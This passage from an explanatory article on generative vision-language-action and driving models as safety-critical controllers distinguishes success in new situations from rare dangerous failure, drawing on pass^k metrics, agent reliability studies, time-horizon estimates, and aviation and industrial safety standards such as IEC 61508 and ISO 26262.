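# Generative models in safety-critical control: performance in new situations and dependable handling of rare ones

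## Background: generative models that control machines

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new samples resembling them, given some context. Chatbots produce text this way, and image generators produce pictures from captions. Engineers now train the same kinds of network to produce movement, such as the path a car should follow for the next few seconds or the joint angles of a robot arm. Such a network acts as a controller. Roboticists call it a policy, meaning a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next.

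Some of these controllers succeed at tasks they weren't trained to do, such as tidying a kitchen in a house that isn't in their training data. But people who approve machines that can kill someone need a controller that has very few dangerous failures over long operation, including in situations that almost never occur. They can easily mistake evidence that a controller handles new situations for evidence that it rarely fails dangerously, especially when the terms are used loosely.

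### One turn of the control cycle

Much of the research concerns the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In most of those recordings, a person steers the robot. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable, given the images and instruction. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a household robot model from Physical Intelligence, expresses this as maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the data, where a is the action, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. This formula rewards resemblance to the demonstrations but does not distinguish harmless deviations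 from dangerous ones.

An action is a short list of numbers. For the simulated robot in *RoboQuest* (2026), the list has twelve entries: six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, one to open or close it, three for the speed of the mobile base and two for the torso. The policy outputs twenty of these lists at a time, enough for one second of movement. Engineers call a batch like this an action chunk.

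Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a later model from Physical Intelligence, describe a whole cycle in detail:

1. Up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear) supply the current view and a few earlier frames, spaced a second apart. The robot adds the positions of its joints.
2. A text prompt names the task and the current subtask, for instance peeling vegetables and picking up the peeler, along with the desired speed and quality. A second generative model can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
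3. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) processes all of this.
4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", starts from random numbers in the shape of a 50-action chunk and refines them in five passes.
5. The robot executes 15 or 25 of the 50 actions. Most of the robots run at 50 actions a second, so this takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A simple conventional controller drives the motors towards each target.
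6. The cameras deliver new images and the cycle repeats. The computation of the next chunk overlaps with the execution of the last one, and the training simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the chunks join smoothly.

Engineers call this kind of control closed loop because each movement changes what the cameras see next. A gripper that misses a cup can try again, because the next image shows the miss. But a small error can also produce a view slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the next action a little worse, and these errors can build up over a long task.

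A robot carries out a chunk open-loop, without using new images to correct its actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) report in *π0*, which introduced the first model of this series, that computing a chunk took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. They nevertheless computed a new chunk only every half second for their 50-hertz robots, which carried out 25 actions in between based on one set of images. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this interval a visual "blind spot" in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field. Half a second matters little when a robot is folding towels, but a car at 17 miles per hour travels almost four metres in that time.

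### Tokens and denoised actions

VLAs generate their numbers in two main ways. The first uses discrete tokens: the network picks each number from a fixed vocabulary, one after another, much as a chatbot picks words. *RT-2* (2023), the model that established the method, divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so an action becomes a short list of integers. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example. Because the network picks tokens in sequence, it takes longer when there are more quantities to control. Newer schemes therefore compress the trajectory before converting it into tokens, as *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) explains.

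With diffusion or flow matching, the network starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a complete chunk. The version in π0 is simple enough to write out. Training takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network sees the mixture and the robot's observations, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. In operation there is no demonstration to consult, so the network starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction. Take a single number. If the noise is −0.4 and the right action is 0.8, the direction is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 arrive at 0.8. (The π0 paper prints the direction with the opposite sign, but A − ε is the one that fits its own stepping rule.)

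Generative models are useful for control because there is often more than one good action. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single answer and is trained to minimise its average error will tend to steer between the two paths, into the obstacle. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) makes this objection to plain regression, which tends to learn the mean of the demonstrated actions even where the machine cannot execute the mean. A generative model can instead draw one of the valid options, but its output then depends on a random draw. The same images can lead to a different movement on the next run, so a single successful trial proves less than it would for a controller that always gives the same output for the same images.

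*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes early vision-language-action models (VLAs) as token-based and more recent ones as using diffusion or flow matching. Some VLAs combine the two approaches. In π0.7, the large network trains on action tokens while the action expert trains by flow matching.

### Rare situations and unfamiliar ones

A situation is in-distribution for a model if it falls within the range of situations in the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it falls outside. Both terms therefore depend on which training data are meant. For example, π0.5 controlled a household robot in homes absent from its data. A new kitchen is unfamiliar relative to the roughly 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots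 and captioned pictures from the web. It is much less clear how unfamiliar a kitchen is relative to all of those data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the data for π0.7 are so broad that they find it hard to quantify how novel their test instructions are.

Zero-shot means done without any training example of that particular task or setting. This term, too, is clear only when we know what was missing from the training data. In one π0.7 experiment, a two-armed robot folded a T-shirt although the training data contained laundry folding only on other robots. The combination of robot and task was new, although folding itself was not. This is still a real achievement, because the new arms were longer and heavier and needed a different way of handling the cloth.

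A rare situation is one that seldom occurs in operation, whatever the training data contain. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, by searching 6.39 million miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes, such as animals on the road or complicated construction zones. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. The published dataset still holds 4,021 such scenes, 2,037 of them for training, so a model trained on them has many examples of situations that a driver almost never meets. Some cities appear only in the test portion and are therefore new to the model, even if they are ordinary to the people who live there.

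The two properties therefore vary independently:

| | Common in operation | Rare in operation |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | Following another car by day in a city that the data cover | A stopped school bus with flashing lights, in a fleet's data that include many of them |
| **Outside the training data** | An ordinary street in a city from which the data contain no drives | An object falling from a truck, of a kind that no recorded drive contains |

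Any one trip is unlikely to involve a school bus that is letting children off, but a large fleet often meets them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The figure is the company's own and counts encounters rather than training examples, but it leaves little doubt that recordings are plentiful. Even with this much data, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a software fix had failed to keep the cars from passing stopped buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

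Researchers often blur the distinction. The common term "long tail" refers to the many kinds of situation that are each rare, but does not specify whether they are rare on the road or in the dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a driving dataset, counts night scenes as long-tail because 88% of recorded scenarios take place by day, even though night falls every day. *OpenLongTail* (2026) has the opposite mismatch, since it uses an NVIDIA collection labelled "ood" as training data for long-tail events. Once a model has trained on those clips, they are no longer out-of-distribution for that model, but the events in them remain just as infrequent on the road. Collecting data can therefore move a situation up a row in the table but not from the right-hand column to the left.

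### What makes control safety-critical

Control is safety-critical when a failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. This depends at least as much on the machine and its surroundings as on the model. If a network's error makes a robot drop a T-shirt, nobody is hurt, but an error of the same size in a car's path may put the car on the pavement.

When a generative model controls a machine, a bad output can cause physical harm, and nobody can undo the action. A filter can block a chatbot's bad paragraph, or a reader can ignore it, but Li and colleagues point out that no content filter can correct the error once a surgical tool has been misapplied or a car has ignored a pedestrian. Checking an action beforehand takes time, and a check that takes too long can make even a correct decision useless. In January 2026 a child ran into the road in front of a Waymo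 car in Santa Monica. By the company's account, which Blad reports, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it struck her. She had minor injuries. No remote supervisor could have reviewed the decision to brake in that time.

So in general no person checks the output before the machine acts on it. Sometimes the machine has time to wait for a human check, but the check doesn't always help. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a case in Austin, also in January, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, so the car illegally passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

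### Where generative controllers are in use

Driving has the clearest case of deployment. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents a company model in which a vision-language component and a generative decoder produce driving actions, and reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. That mileage is for Waymo's whole driving system, and the company kept changing the software during that period, so it can't be credited to any single model. The system carries paying passengers on public roads, whereas much other work on generative driving, including the models that *OpenLongTail* trains and tests, remains in simulation or on recorded data.

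Generative models have performed impressively in demonstrations of robot manipulation. In tests by Black and colleagues, π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. π0.7 operated an espresso machine without extra training for that task, and loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it step by step. The models' developer ran and scored these experiments itself. The results show what the models can do, but not whether a service built on them would work unattended for months among people who never agreed to take part in a test.

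Outside these two areas, "deployed" can mean a pilot on one production line or a fleet of thousands, which provide very different amounts of evidence. Li and colleagues use the word for VLAs in factories, service delivery and farming, but say only that researchers are exploring surgical assistance and care of the elderly.

The survey's six deployment domains are driving, homes, factories, healthcare, public spaces and outdoor field work. It has no headings for drones, power grids, process plants, nuclear reactors or passenger aircraft. This is weak evidence about what laboratories have tried, because a survey of robot policies has little reason to look for a grid controller. For such systems, it matters whether the model advises a person or controls the equipment. If a generative model proposes a switching plan and a grid operator reads it before acting, the operator's judgement is part of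 what keeps the grid safe. If the software executes the plan directly, the model is a controller and needs the same kind of evidence as one that drives a car.

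## Separating two claims: succeeding at something new and rarely failing

Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 had operated an espresso machine without extra training. This is a claim about what the model can do, so one success is decent evidence for it, and a few more make luck an unlikely explanation. The claim still holds if the robot fails on the next attempt, because they didn't claim that it always succeeds.

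The decision to let a driving model carry passengers depends on a different claim, that the model will almost never fail dangerously anywhere in its operating domain (the places, speeds, weather and tasks its makers intend it for). Successes are much weaker evidence for this claim. A very safe car would very likely complete a hundred trips without a crash, but so would a car that crashes once in ten thousand trips, so those trips barely help to tell the two apart. A crash within the hundred would count heavily against the claim, even though "almost never" allows an occasional failure.

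The claim about the espresso machine is a novelty claim, and the claim about the car is a reliability claim. Waymo's trouble with school buses was a reliability problem. Its cars can stop for a school bus, and the regulator's inquiry concerned the times they didn't.

A success rate over many unfamiliar settings lies somewhere between the two claims. If a robot cleans 80% of the new kitchens it enters, this strongly supports the claim that it can succeed at something new, but it still fails in one kitchen out of five.

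### At least one success, or no failures

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other tries. Researchers use two formulas for a run of k tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k tries succeed

If a model has a 0.7 probability of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) is about 0.99999, while the probability that all ten succeed (pass^10) is about 0.028.

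| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in 10 | All 10 succeed | All 1,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99999 | 0.028 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | above 0.99999 | 0.904 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | above 0.99999 | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

The values in the last column differ sharply between a controller that fails three times in ten and one that fails once in a hundred thousand. The values for at least one success are almost the same in every row, so they can't be used to tell these controllers apart.

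The measure pass@k comes from code generation, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit it to earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they used it to score Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short programs. They ran each program against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its output, and counted a problem as solved if any of the k programs written for it passed.

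*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because customer service needs the right result every time. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle, and the agent under test has to follow the shop's rules and update its database correctly. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single try, but it succeeded in all of eight tries on only about 25%.

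Both teams count combinations of runs, because putting the measured p into the formulas gives a biased answer when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs of a task. Five runs make ten possible pairs, of which three contain only successes and nine contain at least one. The estimates for k = 2 are therefore 0.3 for pass^k and 0.9 for pass@k, whereas putting p = 0.6 into the formulas would give 0.36 and 0.84.

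### Who picks the best try

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that the measure is equivalent to letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests choose the best sample. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain had come from the tests.

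Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can benefit from a high pass@k, because they can read four drafts in a few minutes and keep one. A car can't carry out several steering commands and then keep one. Once it has turned, it is in a different place, and the other commands the model might have produced no longer matter.

A driving system can generate several candidate paths before the car moves, but it has to select one to follow without seeing how each would turn out. This is closer to the 44.5% case than to the 77.5% case. Safety depends on how often the whole procedure, including selection, ends in a bad path.

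A developer may also need different settings to do well on each measure. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much the output varies from one sample to the next. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best results with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred. More variety makes it more likely that at least one sample is right, but it can make any given sample worse.

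### Where independence fails

The formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries don't share a cause of failure. The first assumption is far from true of real tasks. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every retail task, it would succeed in all eight of eight tries on about 2% of them (0.61^8). The measured figure was about 25%, because the model nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

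Newer models show the same pattern. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate software products, a model called Kimi-K3 succeeds on 73.8% of tasks on average. If it had that chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in three tries on 98% of tasks and all three times on 40%. The measured figures are 87.6% and 58.8%. In three tries, the model never solves about 12% of the tasks and solves another 29% only some of the time.

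When a machine's failures cluster in a few situations, its average performance can still look good, and a test that omits those situations won't reveal the failures. A car could drive ten thousand trips in clear weather without incident and still fail on most trips in freezing fog. The clear-weather trips are not ten thousand independent samples of the whole operating domain.

The other difficulty is that failures can share a cause. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a scene that confuses one of them will probably confuse the next. Low sun that blinds a camera affects every decision until the car turns a corner. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, draw on experiments in which software agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that engineers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of the parts. Two copies of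 a driving model that each fail once in a thousand scenes would fail together more often than once in a million, and if both have the same blind spot, the second adds almost no protection.

### What happens to reliability when accuracy rises

Most benchmarks report one average, which hides these differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions, to measure what the average leaves out. They are based on a review of how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control. The last column below applies the dimensions to machines.

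| Dimension | What the researchers measured in software agents | Nearest equivalent in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same steps in the same order and cost about the same | Repeated runs of one scene in a simulator |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | Accuracy after tool failures, changes of data format and rewordings of the instruction | A dead camera, a shifted sensor, a reworded command to a robot |
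| Predictability (3 metrics) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | A usable warning before the machine acts |
| Safety (2 metrics) | How often a run breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | How often, and how badly, the machine hurts someone |

The metric for outcome consistency measures reliability separately from accuracy. It takes the share of runs that succeed on each task, p̂, computes (2p̂ − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs of every task scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but only the second agent's failures are confined to particular tasks, which a developer can identify and keep it from attempting.

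The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web research and file handling, and the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that remained after another team checked for errors. They ran each task five times, then again with instructions reworded, faults injected and data formats altered.

Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models did break fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. But agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more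 ways to solve a problem.

The overall score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often models fail. An agent that fails every time gets full marks for outcome consistency. Newer models do fail less often than older ones, but their remaining failures haven't become much easier to foresee or reproduce, which is what matters to anyone trying to guard against them.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat any deterioration in it as a separate hard constraint. An average is a poor summary when a few runs cause nearly all the harm. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and does the worst possible damage in the other 1% therefore scores 0.99. If that score were averaged with the scores for three other dimensions, the harmful runs would lower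 the total by only 0.0025, which a slightly better score for handling reworded inputs could easily cancel out.

### From software agents to machines

None of the numbers carry over to cars or robots. The agents booked flights and searched the web, the researchers used a single software set-up for each benchmark, and another language model judged the violations. Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, enough to detect a fault that occurs once in ten runs but not one that occurs once in a million.

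The method carries over better. An evaluator can run a robot's task repeatedly, reword the command, disconnect a camera, and record how bad each failure was. Two parts need changing. Nobody can repeat a run exactly on a real robot, because the light shifts and the cup never stands in the same place, so only a simulator allows a clean test of consistency. The software agents also gave their confidence after they had finished the task, which is too late for a car.

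Reliability is easier to judge for machines than for software agents. In classical reliability engineering, it is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and that an agent working on the open web has none of these. A robotaxi comes much closer to having all three, because a collision is clearly a failure, the fleet's logs record the miles, and the company decides which streets the cars may use. Pan and colleagues insist that the same three things be specified for AI systems in general. They add that evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer be valid once the developer changes the model.

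Software doesn't have to be as reliable if a person checks its output, such as a grid operator who reads a switching plan before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works without human review.

Emergency autoland systems for light aircraft offer almost no novelty. If the pilot collapses, the system takes over, chooses a runway and lands the aircraft, and it can do nothing else. This narrow scope makes the reliability claim manageable, because engineers can specify what counts as a failure and in which aircraft and conditions the system must work, then test against that list. Rabanser and colleagues cite DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, which calls for deterministic behaviour and extensive testing. A model like π0.7, by contrast,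 is interesting because of its wide range of tasks, but that range leaves a reliability claim without clear boundaries.

### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used this count in October 2025 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy recalled that an early Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that he thought then that the technology was very close.

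He explained the decade that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he said "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, and said more remained.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures by a factor of ten, so if every nine takes the same amount of work, progress looks slower and slower to a passenger. Going from 90% to 99% turns a car that fails every tenth trip into one that fails every hundredth. Someone who rides twice a week will notice that, but could ride for years without noticing the step from 99.99% to 99.999%. If Karpathy's guess is right that a nine took his team about two years, going from one nine to six would take roughly a decade.

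This is an experienced engineer's recollection, not a measurement. Karpathy wasn't sure of the number of nines, and he didn't say whether he was counting trips, miles or something else, which greatly affects what 99.9% means. The assumption that each nine takes the same amount of work could also be optimistic, because a team has to find a failure before it can fix it, and each new nine makes the remaining failures ten times rarer.

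### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best public data on how success changes with the required reliability come from software tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take on each task, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

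The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the horizon is at 80% success. His constant-hazard model assumes that in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, the agent has the same small chance of a mistake that makes it fail the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). This equals 0.8 when t is about 0.32 T, so GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be two minutes.

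Ord has since given up this model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, exp(−(λt)^k). The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually near 0.6, so an agent that has survived the beginning of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

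For a given 50% horizon, a hazard rate that falls over time makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, half of what the constant-hazard model predicts. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon is then about 21 minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is not a reliable estimate, because Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

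The ratio also varies between models. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, although its estimated k was similar to other models'. Part of such a gap may be an artefact. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) warns that errors in estimated task lengths tend to lower 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raise 50% horizons.

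Failures are not independent here either. METR runs each task six times. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six runs for about a third and failed on all six for another third. If each run had been a coin toss, the model would have succeeded on all six for only one task in 64.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Some people would reply that the distinction is temporary because models will become reliable once they are capable enough. There are good reasons to think so. A model that is always right is reliable by definition, as Rabanser and colleagues concede. Many rare situations are also absent from the training data, so a model that handles unfamiliar situations well should be less likely to fail in rare ones. This link between the two claims is probably the best reason to use generative models in a controller at all.

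METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown in very similar ways, and expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend. If this is right and k stays at 0.6, a short task's failure rate falls by a factor of ten each time the 50% horizon grows 46-fold, which is about five and a half doublings. On these assumptions, reliability does follow from capability, but slowly, with the nines arriving at a steady pace as capability grows, much as Karpathy described.

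The weakness is that nobody has measured the trend at the very high success rates that matter here. METR (2026) has 228 tasks in its current suite. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The steady pace at higher rates is therefore extrapolated from success rates of 50% and 80% on software tasks, where a failed run usually does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues also found that consistency hardly improved while accuracy climbed, which counts against a close link. They argue that perfect accuracy is too far off to settle the question in practice, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

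An approver could reasonably give capability scores some weight as evidence of reliability if the scores repeatedly predicted failure rates. To test this, a developer could run several generations of a driving model in the same operating domain, with the same definition of a dangerous failure, and check whether the failure rate falls consistently as capability scores rise. The evidence would be stronger if the developer used the scores to predict the next model's failure rate, published the prediction, and then confirmed it over enough driving. Severe failures would have to fall as fast as minor ones, and the new model would have to keep handling the situations that the old one handled. Until such results have been repeated, a capable new model still needs its own evidence that it rarely fails.

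## Setting the requirement: operating conditions, tolerable failure rates and safety standards

An assessor should write down what "rarely fails" means for a particular machine before anyone tests its controller, because a requirement written afterwards tends to fit whatever the machine achieved. The assessor defines the operating domain, lists the hazards, and gives each hazard a severity grade and a tolerable rate.

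### Where the machine may work and what could go wrong

A written operating domain gives numerical limits where possible, such as a minimum pavement width of 1.5 metres. The machine or its operator must be able to check each limit. For example, a rule against driving in fog only works if the car can detect fog.

Narrowing the domain removes some rare situations but not others. A company can exclude snow by keeping the fleet in the depot when snow is forecast, but a mattress could fall off a van on any road with vans.

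Engineers look for hazards by asking how each function could go wrong. A car might fail to brake, brake too late or too weakly, or brake hard on a motorway for no reason. A failure modes and effects analysis traces the consequences of a part's failure, while a fault tree traces a harmful event back to its causes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, covers both methods. It notes that an exhaustive part-by-part analysis is not feasible for modern microchips, so engineers may analyse functions instead. They have little choice but to do the same for a network of 4 billion parameters, because no single weight has a failure mode of its own.

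### One in a billion flight hours

The same guidance, known as AC 25.1309-1B, matches each grade of severity with a tolerable probability:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
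| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning engineers don't expect it to happen on any aircraft of a given type during the fleet's whole life.

British regulators derived the figure of one in a billion flight hours while certifying Concorde. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them. The figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the FAA states that it is not a target for the accident rate.

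Besides meeting the target failure rate, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure is catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't accepted if experience shows that the failure can occur. A vision-language-action model that steers alone is a single element whose wrong output can kill, so an aircraft designed on these principles couldn't depend on it without a backup.

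When aircraft manufacturers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure, they should usually assign a probability of 1 to any condition the aircraft should handle, such as flying in cloud, even if that condition is rare. By the same reasoning, the calculation for a robotaxi approved for streets with schools would have to assume that a school bus is always present.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

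IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and the standards for cars, railways and process plants build on it. It grades each safety function, such as an emergency stop, by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level has two sets of figures, which people often mix up:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
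|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose a shut-off valve fails one time in 200 when needed. If a plant needs it once a year, it will fail to act about once in 200 years, or roughly 6 times in 10 million hours, which puts the valve in the SIL 2 band in both columns. If the plant needs it every hour, the same valve will fail to act about once in 200 hours, almost 9,000 times as often.

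A network that steers a car operates continuously, so the per-hour figures apply. An emergency brake that acts only when the network makes a mistake could fall under either column, depending on how often those mistakes occur.

The car industry's version, ISO 26262, also grades faults by how often the driving situation arises. A fault that could kill, and that nobody could control, gets the strictest grade (D) if the situation is common but only the mildest (A) if it is very rare. This makes sense for a single situation, but a city contains many very rare situations, and an engineer who grades each one separately can miss their combined risk.

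### A delivery robot at the kerb

Consider a pavement delivery robot that a generative model steers. The numbers here are invented, but the method follows the Concorde calculation.

1. **Operating domain.** The robots use the pavements of one town at walking pace, and stay in when there is ice. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,500 hours a year, accumulates 2.5 million hours a year.
2. **Hazard.** A robot rolls off the kerb when it shouldn't, and a cyclist or driver hits it or swerves.
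3. **Severity.** Someone could die.
4. **Total budget.** The town decides to tolerate one expected death in 40 years of service. That is one death per 100 million hours, from all hazards together.
5. **Share for this hazard.** The assessor has listed ten hazards that could kill and divides the budget equally, so each may cause one death per billion hours.
6. **Tolerable rate.** Suppose there is a vehicle close enough to be in danger one time in ten, and one in a hundred of those encounters is fatal. On average, then, a robot would roll off the kerb 1,000 times for each death. The tolerable rate is therefore one such error per million hours, or two to three a year across the fleet.

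Suppose the model makes this error once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times too often. The company could add a separate sensor that cuts the motors at the kerb, but the sensor would have to catch at least 99 errors in 100. Each robot would need it about once in four years, so the per-demand figures apply. In those figures, a 1 in 100 chance of failure is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the model made the error once in 1,000 hours, each robot would need the sensor two or three times a year, and the company would have to use the per-hour figures.

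The fourth step is a political decision that depends on the size of the fleet, because ten times as many robots with the same failure rate would cause ten times as many deaths.

Rare situations can make the calculation wrong at the sixth step. For example, roadworks may block the pavement and also push traffic towards the kerb, so that a vehicle is much more likely to be close just when the model is most likely to make a mistake. The FAA warns engineers to check for this kind of dependence whenever they multiply the probability of a condition by the probability of a failure.

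### No complete specification

Safety standards developed around parts that wear out and programs that people write. For complex aircraft software, regulators rely on development assurance, in which engineers write requirements and then check by review and testing that the design meets them.

A learned controller has no complete set of requirements to check it against. Nobody can define in camera pixels what a child about to step into the road looks like, which is largely why engineers train a network for the job. The training data take the place of a specification, but they only show what to do in the recorded scenes. A reviewer can confirm that the training software works correctly and still not know what the network will do in a different scene. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI at SIL 2 and above, even in the limited role of correcting faults.

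The failure rate also has a different origin. A relay fails because it ages, whereas a network with fixed weights fails when it meets a situation that it handles badly. Its rate of dangerous failures is

λ = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + …

where each r is how many times per hour the machine meets one kind of situation, and q is the probability that it fails dangerously there. Suppose one kind of situation comes up once in 10,000 hours and the delivery robot's model rolls off the kerb half the time. That adds one error per 20,000 hours, which is 50 times the tolerable rate, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. The values of r also change when the company moves the robots to another town, so the failure rate can rise without any change to the model.

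### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. The camera works and the software runs as its developers built it, but the network mistakes a white lorry for open sky. The standard calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and divides scenarios into four areas:

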